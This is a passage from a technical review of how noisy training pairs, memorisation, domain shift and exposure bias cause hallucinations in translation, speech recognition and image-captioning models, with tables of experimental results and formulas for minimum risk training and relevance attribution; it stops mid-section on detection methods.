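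The overall noise rate of 12% is then misleading, because the rate is close to 100% for sources that resemble WMT text and close to zero for sentences from talks. The 21 sentences resemble WMT text, so the hallucination rates in the table are probably higher, and the loss of BLEU probably lower, than if the same amount of noise were spread evenly over all sources. The uneven noise would also explain why unique-unique noise had such a strong effect. If only 12% of the targets for WMT-like sources were unrelated, search should rarely select one over a correct translation. When nearly all of them are unrelated, the source does little to help the model predict the target. Perhaps more surprisingly, most of the 21 translations were not hallucinations, which means that much of what the model had learned from the talks carried over.

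The choice of corpus only partly explains the stable test score. Khayrallah and Koehn took their shuffled sentences from the clean corpus, so nothing in the source sentences marked a pair as mismatched. Even so, adding 10% and 20% of this noise lowered BLEU by only 0.7 and 0.9. Raunak and colleagues added noise equal to about 13% of their clean data. If they had drawn their unique-unique noise from the talks, they might have expected a drop of only about one BLEU point.

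### The same patterns in speech

Frieske and Shi (2024), in *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition*, repeated the experiment with LibriSpeech, using 360 hours of audiobook recordings in about 104,000 clips. For each of the four patterns, they added 10,000 mismatched clips, which they give as 8% of the data. The mismatched clips appear to come from LibriSpeech too, so a model could not have recognised them by their sound. LibriSpeech has one test set of clear recordings ("test-clean") and one of more difficult recordings ("test-other").

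| Noise | WER on test-clean | WER on test-other |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.27% | 15.65% |
| Unique-unique | 8.47% | 19.80% |
| Unique-repeat | 16.78% | 38.69% |
| Repeat-unique | 6.99% | 17.61% |
| Repeat-repeat | 10.71% | 21.34% |

Repeated targets more than doubled the word error rate on both test sets, mostly because the model copied training targets into its transcripts. In translation, the same pattern had lowered the score by only 0.4 BLEU. The difference supports the view that Raunak and colleagues' choice of corpus limited the drop in their test score, although the two experiments also differ in task and measure.

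Clear speech should be less vulnerable to repeated targets than translation, but the clips average over 12 seconds, and long outputs are more vulnerable. The repeat-repeat set used ten pairs. If the unique-repeat set also had ten targets, each made up about 0.9% of all transcripts. A correct 40-token transcript has a probability below 0.9% if its average token probability is below about 0.89. A model will fall below that average more often on difficult recordings, and the error rate did rise much more on test-other, by 23 points compared with 9.5.

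Unique mismatches had a smaller effect. Frieske and Shi counted a transcript as a hallucination if it had a high word error rate, was fluent according to a language model, and differed greatly in meaning from the reference. By this automatic test, hallucinations made up 8% of the unique-repeat model's transcripts and only 1% to 2% of the other models'. Because there were so few cases, they doubled the noise to 16% to get clearer patterns.

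They also added one second of random noise to the start of each test clip. The idea came from translation research, where adding a word to the start of a source sentence can make a model hallucinate, especially on memorised sentences. The added noise increased hallucinations in the unique-unique model but hardly affected the model trained on clean data. Random noise throughout the clip did not have this effect, but made the models confuse similar sounds more often.

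Most of the unique-unique model's hallucinations were new sentences, apart from an occasional name or term from the training transcripts. The random noise at the start probably caused wrong first words, and a model trained on varied noise then tends to continue without using the source. In one of Frieske and Shi's examples, a sentence about a Captain Lake who no longer looked like a London dandy became a long dialogue between a girl called Annabel and her aunt.

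The speech and translation results differ on oscillation. Frieske and Shi found it mainly in the repeat-repeat model and write that this agrees with Raunak and colleagues. But in translation, oscillation came from the repeat-unique model, and the repeat-repeat model reproduced its memorised targets with hardly any repetition. The results may conflict because the translation models were tested on the sources repeated in their training data, whereas the speech models were tested on new recordings, on which repeat-unique noise made little difference.

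The two groups also identified oscillation differently. Frieske and Shi looked for a high word error rate combined with a close similarity to the reference, so their category includes transcripts that are largely correct but end in repetition, such as "indeed ah" transcribed as "a ay indeed" followed by a string of further "ay"s. The translation group counted an output as an oscillatory hallucination only if it was an inadequate translation.

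Raunak and colleagues hoped developers could use the type of hallucination to trace the bad pairs behind it. But a loop is weak evidence for any particular kind of noise if it can come from repeat-unique pairs in one experiment and repeat-repeat pairs in another. A stock sentence that appears word for word in the training data is a better clue, because repeated targets led models to output such sentences in both translation and speech recognition.

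### Wrong answers and captions for images

Gou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted but Not Broken*, ran a similar experiment with images. They used LLaVA-1.5, a system that connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model so that it can describe pictures and answer questions about them. They first trained it on about 600,000 captioned images, then on 100,000 instructions with answers. They had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite up to 60% of these answers so that they sounded plausible but contradicted the image. For example, a lobster sandwich became a turkey sandwich, and three giraffes became two.

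When 60% of the training answers were wrong, the average score on 11 benchmarks fell from 61.7 to 39.1. A model trained on only 40,000 samples, all correct, scored 59.3, so most of the loss came from the wrong answers rather than from having fewer right ones.

At 50% the average was 49.1, but the size of the drop depended heavily on the type of question. The score on POPE, which asks whether an object is present in an image, fell from 84.3 to 62.9, while scores on the three multiple-choice benchmarks fell by only 1.5 to 3.7 points. The earlier condition for noise to outweigh the correct data, e/M > (1 − e)/N, may explain the difference. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so when half of the answers are reversed, the right and wrong answers are equally common in the training data. With four options, if the corruption spreads evenly over the three wrong answers, each gets about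 17% of the training answers and the right one keeps 50%.

The noise also affected only the kind of input it came with, as in the translation experiments. When Gou and colleagues corrupted all but one type of question, the model did about as well on that type as a model trained on clean data, even though most of its training data was wrong. The instructions make the types easy to tell apart, since some ask for "a single word or phrase" and others for the letter of an option.

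The corrupted model could still give many of the right answers. Gou and colleagues estimated how much each weight mattered for wrong answers and for right ones, then switched off weights that mattered mainly for the wrong ones. Disabling 1.4% of the weights raised the average from 39.1 to 57.1. The noise had mostly changed which answers the model gave, without destroying its ability to interpret images. However, this noise came in the last stage of training, after the image encoder and language model had already learned from other data. A model trained on noisy pairs from the start might not recover so easily.

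An experiment on the reverse task, generating images from captions, found that a little noise can help. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models*, swapped captions between images in CC3M, a large set of captioned images from the web, at rates from 2.5% to 20%. Rates up to 7.5% improved the quality and variety of the generated images, and their average fit to the prompt as measured by CLIP. At higher rates these gains shrank, and some scores became worse than with clean data. Slight noise also helped when GPT-4 rewrote captions to partly contradict their images, which is closer to the noise in real web data. Chen and colleagues explain the benefit by showing, for a simplified model, that slight noise stops the generated images from staying too close to the training examples.

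There are reasons to doubt that a translator or captioner would benefit in the same way. When two images swap captions, the training target is still a genuine image. An image generator also samples its output at random instead of searching for the most probable image, so it doesn't tend to reproduce a rare kind of noise more often than it occurred in training. Image generators use a technique called guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the caption. Training on images with random captions resembles training on images without captions, so guidance probably removes some of its effect. An average improvement over 50,000 generated images could also hide a small number that ignore the prompt.

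Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your Text-to-Image Model Robust to Caption Noise?*, argue that even small errors in captions do harm, but their experiment cannot isolate the effect of those errors. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 further on 400,000 images with three sets of captions: the original web text and the output of two captioning models. Using GPT-4o, they estimated that between 17% and 20% of the objects mentioned in each set were not in the image. Training on the set with the highest rate, 19.7%, gave the best results, with 41.5% of generated images matching details of the prompt, against 36.5% for the original captions. But its captions were about 15 times as long as the originals, and the extra detail may have outweighed the errors.

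Yu and colleagues showed that the choice of captions has a lasting effect. As training went on, the predictions of models trained on different captions moved further apart and stayed apart. This result does not show which part of the difference comes from hallucinated objects.

### From artificial noise to web data

Artificial noise is usually cruder than the errors in web data, where misaligned pairs often share part of their meaning. Meng and colleagues therefore simulate misalignment with more similar sentences when they test how well methods handle noise. The small losses that Khayrallah and Koehn measured with shuffled pairs therefore do not prove that real misalignment is harmless, especially since BLEU barely changes when a translation alters a name or adds a clause.

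The repetition in these experiments is also extreme. In Raunak and colleagues' experiments, each repeated target made up 0.55% of the training data. In a collection of a billion pairs, one sentence would have to occur 5.5 million times to reach the same share. A sentence could more easily make up 0.55% of the pairs within a narrow class of inputs, such as silent audio. None of the translation or speech experiments tested how much this concentration matters by varying the noise rate for one class of input while holding the total amount of noise constant.

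Many current systems start from a language model that has already learned to write and often to translate. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate* (2024) added noise to the small sets of translations used to adapt such models. When the data was noisy, training on 32 examples worked as well as training on 1,024, and sometimes better. A few examples can apparently bring out an existing ability without teaching the model much of the noise, so experiments on networks trained from scratch may overstate the risk for these systems. Those experiments are more relevant to models such as Whisper, which learned its task from weakly supervised pairs.

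Raunak and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger systems, since collecting data from the web at scale always brings in some invalid pairs. Their experiment shows that such pairs can cause hallucinations, but it is too small to predict how often this happens in practice. In a test of 21 sentences, a single hallucination is a rate of 4.8%, well above the rates reported for translation systems on familiar kinds of text.

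## Experiments with unfamiliar inputs and exposure bias

Models can also hallucinate when their training pairs match, and the risk rises when the input differs from the training data. Researchers have tested this by slightly changing sentences that a model translates well, and by giving models text or speech from fields they were not trained on.

### Adding one word to the source

In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2018, usually cited as Lee and colleagues), Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues inserted a single token into source sentences and looked for translations that changed completely. They left out sentences the model already translated badly. For the rest, they compared the translations with and without the extra token, using an adjusted BLEU score that counts only single words and word pairs. They counted a hallucination if the score was at most 0.01 on a scale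 from 0 to 1, which means the two translations had almost no words in common.

According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the paper, the method made a recurrent network hallucinate on 73% of German–English test sentences with greedy decoding and 48% with beam search. Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks, and a very small transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. Adding a perturbed copy of every source sentence to the training data lowered the rate, but mostly for the types of token and the positions that the copies covered.

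Raunak and colleagues suspected that the most fragile sentences are those that a model has memorised. They trained ten small transformers, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 German–English pairs, so that an average pair was missing from the training data of three or four models. They then calculated a memorisation value for each pair i:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{models trained with } i} M(\hat y_i, y_i) \;-\; \operatorname*{average}_{\text{models trained without } i} M(\hat y_i, y_i)$$

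Here ŷᵢ is a model's translation of the source, yᵢ is the target in the data, and M measures their overlap from 0 to 1. A value near 1 means that models produce the target only if they were trained on that pair.

The researchers took the 100 pairs with the highest memorisation values and 100 other pairs at random, then added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each source sentence. At least one of the words caused a hallucination in 51 of the memorised sentences, but in only one of the random ones. Each group had 3,000 combinations of word and sentence, of which 431 caused hallucinations in the memorised group and one did in the random group.

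These figures use chrF, which measures overlap in short sequences of characters. The counts were 42 and 2 sentences with BLEU, and 8 and 4 with exact matches of the whole sentence, so the size of the contrast depends on the measure of memorisation.

The definition of the memorisation value suggests why these sentences are fragile. An extra word turns the source into a new sentence, and if the model can no longer retrieve the stored target, it has to translate a sentence it never learned to translate.

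This can happen without mismatched pairs, since the pair with the repeated "gobble", which scored 0.94, was a correct translation. Preventing all memorisation could also make a model worse. Raunak and colleagues draw on a theory by the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman that memorising a rare example helps a model with other examples of the same rare kind.

Unknown words also trigger ungrounded output. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) inserted either a token for an unknown word or the common Romanian word *e* into 200 well-translated Romanian sentences. The unknown token damaged the translations far more, especially near the start of the sentence.

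Altered inputs cause hallucinations much less often in larger models. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested the M2M-100 translation models, which have up to 12 billion parameters, and the version of ChatGPT available in March 2023. They had the models translate English sentences into 31 languages after adding misspellings, capitalization errors or a common word at the start. None of the models hallucinated in the five languages with the most training data. In the seven with the least, the average hallucination rates were between 0.06% and 0.3%.

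Part of the drop from the earlier rates comes from differences between the tests. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues used only the fifth of sentences that the models translated best, whereas Raunak and colleagues chose fragile ones and tried 30 words on each. Even so, a stray word is clearly much less dangerous to a large model than it was to the networks of 2018.

### A medical translator on other subjects

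A change of subject is a more realistic test, because people use translation systems on all kinds of text. Wang and Sennrich trained German–English transformers on medical text, then tested them on more medical text and on four other domains: information technology, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged samples of the translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source.

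The models hallucinated in 1% to 2% of the medical translations and in 33% to 35% of the others. BLEU fell from about 58 to about 10.

The hallucinations often resembled the training text. A German sentence telling the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", a typical warning from a medicine leaflet. The first two words are a reasonable start, since the source contains *nicht* ("not"). But many warnings also begin with "do not", and the model continued with one of them. It could have learned the warning from correct training pairs.

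Wang and Sennrich suggest that exposure bias makes such errors worse. Teacher forcing supplies only correct earlier words, so a model can learn to rely on them heavily and is not trained to return to the source after a mistake.

### Why a wrong start survives

Outside the medical domain, Wang and Sennrich's standard model assigned clearly higher probability to correct translations than to random sentences only for the first few tokens. They took these random sentences, which they call "distractors", from the medical test set and matched each one in length to the correct translation.

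The comparison slightly favours the distractors, which are medical English like the model's training data, while the correct translations come from domains absent from that data. Some of the similarity may therefore reflect familiar wording rather than weak use of the source. However, Wang and Sennrich report similar trends for medical sources, where both texts were in the familiar domain. The main difference was at the start, where the model gave the correct translation much higher probabilities than the distractor.

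The first few tokens matter because they determine whether a search drops the wrong output in time. Suppose that a correct translation of ten tokens has a probability of 0.2 for its first token and 0.4 for each of the others. A stock sentence of the same length has 0.05 for its first token and 0.5 for each of the others. Their total probabilities are

$$0.2 \times 0.4^9 \approx 5.2 \times 10^{-5} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.05 \times 0.5^9 \approx 9.8 \times 10^{-5}$$

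so the stock sentence is nearly twice as probable. Greedy decoding would miss it, but a beam of four might keep both openings and return the stock sentence. On a familiar source, the first token of the stock sentence might have a probability of only 0.0005. Its total would fall to about one in a million, and it would lose even if nothing else had changed.

In this account, an unfamiliar source makes the model uncertain how to begin. Because the model relies on earlier words, it can continue a wrong opening with little penalty, and a wide search makes the resulting output more likely to be chosen. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) cites a similar hypothesis, that hallucinations occur when a model relies too much on the target text and too little on the source. Under this account, hallucinations can occur without noisy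 training data, though mismatched pairs would add to the problem.

### Training on the model's own translations

If exposure bias contributes to hallucination, training a model on its own output should reduce it. Wang and Sennrich tested this with minimum risk training, which minimises the expected loss of the translations that the model itself produces:

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\;\sum_{\tilde y \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \tilde P(\tilde y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\tilde y, y)$$

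D is the training data, θ stands for the model's weights, and S(x) is a set of candidate translations sampled from the model. The loss Δ compares a candidate with the target y. Wang and Sennrich used 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score, so a candidate that shares no words with the target has a loss close to 1. They sampled four candidates for each source and did not add the target to the set.

The weight of each candidate comes from its probability, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1:

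$$\tilde P(\tilde y \mid x;\theta) = \frac{P(\tilde y \mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{S}(x)} P(y' \mid x;\theta)^{\alpha}}$$

They set α to 0.005, which makes the weights almost equal. A candidate that is a million times as probable as another gets only about 7% more weight.

Differentiating the risk for one pair shows what the training does:

$$\nabla \mathcal{R} = \alpha \sum_{\tilde y \in \mathcal{S}(x)} \tilde P(\tilde y \mid x;\theta)\,\bigl[\Delta(\tilde y,y) - \bar\Delta\bigr]\,\nabla \log P(\tilde y \mid x;\theta)$$

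where Δ̄ is the weighted average loss of the candidates. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so it makes a candidate less probable if its loss is above average and more probable if its loss is below average. With losses of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, for example, the average is about 0.65. The last candidate becomes less probable and the other three more probable. If the last candidate is a fluent hallucination, the model learns to avoid it, which teacher forcing cannot teach directly because the model's own hallucinations never appear in the data.

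The same formula suggests that minimum risk training should be fairly insensitive to completely mismatched pairs. If the target is unrelated to the source, all four candidates have a loss near 1, so none is far from the average and the pair has little effect. But log loss penalizes such a pair heavily. Wang and Sennrich did not test this by adding noise, and partly mismatched targets could still reward the wrong details.

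They first trained each model in the usual way and then continued with minimum risk training. Half of the models also used label smoothing, a common technique that reserves a little probability for tokens other than the correct one. The table gives the share of hallucinations outside the medical domain, with BLEU in brackets.

| Training | Beam of 1 | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% (8.9) | 35% (9.7) | 37% (9.3) |
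| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% (9.1) | 29% (10.2) | 33% (9.9) |
| Label smoothing | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

With a beam of four, minimum risk training lowered the rate from 35% to 29% without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% with it. Both reductions, measured on 500 translations per system, were statistically significant. With beams of 1 and 50, the researchers judged only 200 translations per system. That was too few for any single difference to be convincing, but all four differences were in the same direction.

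BLEU was a poor guide to hallucination here. Label smoothing alone raised BLEU by 1.5 points with a beam of four, nearly twice the largest gain from minimum risk training, but reduced the hallucination rate by only two percentage points.

Wider beams increased hallucination in every system. However, even greedy decoding had hallucination rates of 24% to 28%, so a wide search explains only part of the problem. In many cases, the word the model ranked highest must have led the output away from the source.

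*Hallucination* reports that Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite, with fewer hallucinations under beam search than under greedy decoding. The inputs may explain the difference. The model normally translated their test sentences well, so beam search could recover a good translation when the extra token misled greedy decoding. For a sentence from an unknown domain, the probable translations may not include a good one.

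### The hallucinations that remained

About four-fifths of the hallucinations were still there after minimum risk training. Wang and Sennrich accordingly call exposure bias only "partially to blame".

Minimum risk training makes the model continue from its own words, but it also calculates the loss on the whole translation instead of each token. Either change could have reduced hallucination. The effect of exposure bias alone might therefore be smaller than the improvement, so the result doesn't show that exposure bias causes exactly one-fifth of the hallucinations.

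It might also be larger. The researchers used minimum risk training on medical sentences, where the model seldom hallucinates, so the candidates probably included few of the errors it makes on the Koran or subtitles. They also sampled only four candidates per sentence.

Some of the remaining errors probably come from the encoder. If a word was missing from the training data, or appeared there only with a different meaning, the encoder's vectors may not contain enough information for a correct translation, however the decoder was trained. After minimum risk training, the sentence about those who deny the truth became "Do not apply to dleugner". The last word is a fragment of the German *Ableugner* ("denier"). The translation is still bad, but it is based partly on the unfamiliar source word, and a reader can see that something has gone wrong.

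### Whether errors spread through a sentence

Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* that researchers overstate how much early errors damage the rest of a translation. The usual evidence for this damage was that the second half of a translated sentence tends to be worse than the first. They tested whether accumulating errors explain the difference by training transformers to write from right to left. If they do, these models should do better on the right half, which they write first.

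Which half of the output scored higher depended on the language pair, not on the writing direction. In translation from German to English, English to German and English to Chinese, the left half scored higher in both directions. For German to English, the left and right halves scored 10.2 and 8.4 BLEU when the model wrote from left to right, and 9.4 and 7.8 when it wrote from right to left. These scores are low because each half was compared with the whole reference. In Japanese, the right half scored higher in both directions.

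Wu and colleagues attribute this to grammar. English usually puts the main subject first and adds details later, while Japanese puts modifiers before the word they describe. In the training text, word sequences were more frequent and predictable in the left half of sentences in English, German and Chinese, and in the right half in Japanese.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models the correct earlier words at test time, as in training, which removes exposure bias. All the scores rose, and the half a model wrote second always gained more than the half it wrote first. For English to Chinese from left to right, the second half gained 2.6 points and the first half 1.7. Early errors therefore do spread to later words, but some of the gap between the halves remained even when the earlier words were correct.

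These findings are compatible with those of Wang and Sennrich. Wu and colleagues tested their models on the kinds of text they were trained on, where a correct opening is usually far more probable than a wrong one. Wang and Sennrich also found little benefit on such text. With label smoothing, minimum risk training barely changed the medical score, from 58.9 to 58.8, but raised the average for the other domains from 11.2 to 12.0. They found the same pattern in a system that translates German into Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland. Its score did not change on legal text like its training data, but rose from 18.0 to 18.7 on blogs.

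Comparing the halves of a sentence is also a weak test for hallucination. If a translation is wrong from its first word, both halves are equally bad, so the error adds nothing to the gap between them that Wu and colleagues studied. Their objection holds for ordinary loss of accuracy on familiar text, but it leaves open how much exposure bias contributes to the rarer failures in which the whole output is unrelated to the source.

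### Making the earlier words less useful

A model can learn to rely more on the source even when trained only with correct earlier words. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2021) added artificial pairs in which the earlier target words are a poor guide to the next one. In some pairs they reversed the order of the target words. In others they replaced words in the source and their translations in the target with random dictionary entries, or rearranged the target to follow the source's word order. They used a special token in the source to mark the kind of output to produce, and finished with a round of ordinary translation training.

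These systems were trained on talks. With all three kinds of artificial pairs, the English–German score on other talks rose from 24.7 to 26.4 BLEU. The score rose much more on unfamiliar text, from 9.5 to 15.9 on medical text and from 3.0 to 13.2 on text about information technology.

Hallucinations also declined. The researchers automatically classified a translation as a hallucination if its adjusted BLEU score was below 10 out of 100 and the competing system scored at least 20 points higher. These were rare in talks and common in the other domains. In almost all comparisons, the new training removed more of the standard system's hallucinations, and introduced fewer new ones, than two existing methods that replace words at random. An ordinary bad translation can also score this low, so the automatic counts are less reliable than Wang and Sennrich's human judgements.

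The result matters for the debate on exposure bias because the training still used teacher forcing, so the models had no more practice at recovering from their own mistakes than before. The experiment changed how useful the earlier words were in training. This suggests that excessive reliance on those words is a large part of the problem, and that developers can reduce that reliance without sampling from the model.

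One of the artificial tasks was to copy the source into the target, which produces the same kind of pair that had ruined Khayrallah and Koehn's neural system. Here, the model scored as well as or slightly better than the standard system in all six translation directions. The special token, which copies in web data lack, probably allowed the model to separate copying from translation, and the final round of training would have weakened any tendency to copy.

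All of these results come from small datasets of 133,000 to 188,000 pairs. In a preliminary test with 4.5 million pairs, the method improved German-to-English translation by about one BLEU point but did not improve English-to-German translation.

### Unfamiliar speech

*Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 speech recognisers on recordings from many domains, including audiobooks, medical consultations and air traffic control. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini compared each transcript with the correct text and judged whether it contained fabricated or contradictory content. The paper's hallucination error rate (HER) is the share of transcripts with such content.

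This definition includes more than detached output, but it excludes repetitive loops. One example of a hallucination in the instructions to GPT-4o mini replaces paracetamol with amoxicillin and rest with surgery. On 500 transcripts, most of them with a high word error rate, GPT-4o mini's labels matched a human annotator's 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 71% of the time. Its labels matched those of an automatic test based on Frieske and Shi's only 10% of the time, so the hallucination rates in Frieske and Shi's noise experiments could change considerably with another test.

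The paper's summary gives a correlation of 0.91 between HER and distribution shift, another name for domain shift. To calculate such a correlation, Atwany and colleagues measured how much each model's HER rose from LibriSpeech to each other dataset, then compared the rise with that dataset's distance from LibriSpeech. To measure distance, they took the squared difference between a network's average internal vectors for the two sets of recordings and averaged it over the network's layers.

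The 0.91 therefore describes whole datasets, of which there are only about a dozen. It does not mean that one can predict hallucinations in individual recordings that accurately. It also does not measure distance from a model's training data. Atwany and colleagues chose LibriSpeech because most recognisers do extremely well on it, but Whisper was trained on web audio, so a YouTube interview may be closer to its training data than an audiobook is.

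Unfamiliar recordings are often difficult in other ways too. People in meetings interrupt each other, and phones in a home pick up background noise. Word error rates also rose with distance, and the correlation was almost as strong as it was for HER. HER's correlation with distance is good evidence that recognisers fabricate more outside clean, read speech, but it can't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty.

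Atwany and colleagues' comparison of model types bears more directly on exposure bias. Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual system from Meta, have decoders that predict each word partly from the words they have already produced. HuBERT and wav2vec2 have only an encoder, which labels short slices of audio, so errors in their earlier output cannot cause later ones in the same way. The table gives the HER of four models, with the word error rate in brackets.

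| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T large | HuBERT large | wav2vec2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 0.3% (2.2%) | 0.5% (3.4%) | 0.1% (2.2%) | 0.0% (6.5%) |
| Mock medical consultations | 4.5% (19.2%) | 27.4% (44.5%) | 12.0% (32.2%) | 13.7% (47.9%) |
| Conversation from YouTube | 7.9% (15.5%) | 23.5% (44.0%) | 2.4% (21.3%) | 6.2% (43.4%) |
| Meetings | 10.1% (23.4%) | 46.2% (63.7%) | 29.5% (44.4%) | 22.7% (53.0%) |
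| Court proceedings | 15.4% (18.8%) | 30.0% (34.2%) | 20.4% (30.2%) | 14.8% (32.6%) |
| Recordings made at home | 15.8% (32.4%) | 34.6% (58.9%) | 14.3% (58.5%) | 18.6% (64.0%) |
| Air traffic control | 17.6% (65.3%) | 62.3% (76.6%) | 11.0% (50.0%) | 19.6% (63.0%) |

Atwany and colleagues conclude that encoder-only models hallucinate less relative to their overall errors. These models do have a lower ratio of HER to word error rate, but a model can have a low ratio simply because it makes many ordinary mistakes. On the recordings made at home, GPT-4o mini found mainly phonetic errors in 73% of wav2vec2's transcripts and 31% of Whisper's. In absolute terms, HuBERT had a lower HER than Whisper large-v3 on only four of the 13 datasets in the full comparison, and wav2vec2 did on only three.

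The YouTube conversations provide the strongest evidence that the decoder has a harmful effect. HuBERT made more word errors than Whisper on them, but its HER was less than a third of Whisper's. On meetings, however, HuBERT's HER was nearly three times Whisper's.

Whisper was also trained on far more transcribed speech, which may compensate for any weakness in its decoder. In addition, the judge can count garbled transcripts towards the HER, because a transcript can contradict the correct text without being fluent. On recordings with noise designed to mislead speech recognisers, HuBERT had a word error rate of 110% and an HER of 100%. A person would probably call many of those transcripts gibberish, so the HER of encoder-only models may overstate how often they produce fluent but invented text.

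A test that altered the same clips gave clearer support to the view that decoders add a risk. Shifting the pitch or changing the speed raised both error rates by roughly 242% for Whisper and SeamlessM4T, while the HER of wav2vec2 rose by 50%. These increases are relative, however, and a model that starts with more errors has less room for a large relative increase.

Size had a strong effect within the Whisper family, although the gain beyond the medium model was small. On a dataset with accents from around the world, the smallest model had an HER of 50.6%, the medium model 3.1% and the first large model 2.5%. All these models' decoders were trained with teacher forcing, so exposure bias alone cannot explain the difference. A larger model probably recognises more of the unfamiliar speech and so guesses less.

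None of these speech experiments ran the more direct test of changing the earlier words while keeping the audio the same. *CONCOR* (2026) describes a test of this kind for image description. It selects 120 images for which a model's first sentence mentions no absent object, and makes the model continue after either a neutral passage or a descriptive one. The score is the share of objects mentioned in the continuation that are not in the image. Neither passage introduces a false object, so the test measures the influence of earlier wording in general. To test whether one invented object leads to others, researchers would also need to compare a correct opening with one that contains an invented object.

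## Measurements inside trained models

If models hallucinate because they rely too heavily on their own earlier words, the source should have less influence on their calculations when they hallucinate. Researchers have measured this influence in translation models, with mixed results. In speech recognition, researchers have altered parts of Whisper's network to find out what stops it from producing words when the audio contains no speech.

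### Dividing a prediction between the source and the earlier words

Attention weights can overstate how much a translation model uses the source. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* that models often give a large cross-attention weight to the token that marks the end of the source, even though this token passes on almost no information. The more weight it received, the more the decoder drew on the earlier output words.

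Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, used layerwise relevance propagation instead. The method starts from the score of the model's most probable next token and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the units that produced it. Suppose unit i sends the value z_ij to unit j in the next layer. Ignoring constant terms, the relevance of unit i is

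$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\,R_j$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. If three units send 3, 1 and −2 to the same unit, they receive three quarters, one quarter and none of its relevance. The total is therefore the same in every layer. Attention layers don't have this simple form, so Voita and colleagues use an approximation for them.

At the end of the calculation, all the relevance lies with the source tokens and the earlier target tokens, called the prefix. With the total scaled to 1, the shares at step t satisfy

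$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1$$

The first token has no prefix, so the source's share is 1. If the source's share for a later token were 0.6, the prefix would account for the other 0.4. A wrong prediction can have a high source share, because these figures only describe where a prediction came from.

### Random openings, more data and minimum risk training

Voita and colleagues trained English–French transformers on between one million and 30 million pairs and averaged the shares over 1,000 test pairs. The source's share fell gradually as the translation grew longer, then dropped sharply at the token that ends the output.

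They then made a model continue from the openings of unrelated French sentences. The source's share was much lower at every position, even after a single unrelated token. The mixture calculation predicts something similar, since a word or two of noise is enough to displace the source. But exposure bias also predicts this drop, because teacher forcing trains a model only on correct openings.

Minimum risk training, which trains a model on its own translations, gave the highest source share after random openings. Replacing 10% of the target words with random words during training also raised the share, while doing the same to source words lowered it. These results support Wang and Sennrich's suggestion that ordinary training makes models depend too much on earlier words.

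More training data also raised the source's share. The smaller datasets were random samples from the same collection, so all of them should have had about the same proportion of bad pairs. Too little data can therefore lower the source's share even when the noise level stays the same. Ferrando and colleagues found a related pattern in an M2M-100 model, which used the source less when translating English into Zulu or Xhosa than into French or Spanish.

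### Hallucinations that the model produced itself

A random opening puts a model in an unlikely situation. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, by Weijia Xu and colleagues, instead examined hallucinations that a model produced without one. They altered English sentences by misspelling or capitalising words or inserting a token at the start, and collected 2,200 cases in which a reasonable Chinese translation turned into an unrelated one.

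The source's share was about 0.1 higher for hallucinations than for the original translations, though it should have been lower if hallucination meant ignoring the source. Voita and colleagues had already found that models use the source more when continuing their own translations than when continuing human ones, so random openings may be a poor substitute for real hallucinations.

The hallucinating model did, however, rely on a small part of the source, mostly near the beginning, and it kept relying on the same part from one output word to the next. In a normal translation, the important source words change as the translation proceeds. A high total share can hide this problem, because a model that bases every output word on the same source word is still using the source.

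Xu and colleagues used these patterns to build a detector with fewer than 400 parameters. They tested it on translations labelled by bilingual annotators and measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random translation that isn't one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 91.4% on German–English legal text and 96.5% on English–Chinese talks. The translation model's own probability, used the same way, scored 37.7% and 49.8%.

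The detector performed less well where hallucinations were rare. Nine of the 20 translations it rated most suspicious, out of 10,000 news sentences, were hallucinations. It could also miss cases where the model mistranslated a long passage of rare words.

### Source contribution against plain probability

Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, found more support for the original idea. They used Ferrando and colleagues' method to calculate the source's average share for the 3,415 German–English translations that Guerreiro and colleagues' annotators had labelled. The method treats each internal vector as a sum of parts from different tokens and measures how close each part is to the whole.

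They compared this share with the model's average log-probability per token, the best detector in earlier tests on these translations. They also compared it with LaBSE, a separate model that measures whether sentences in different languages have similar meanings. Precision here is the proportion of flagged translations that are hallucinations when the detector is set to catch 90% of hallucinations.

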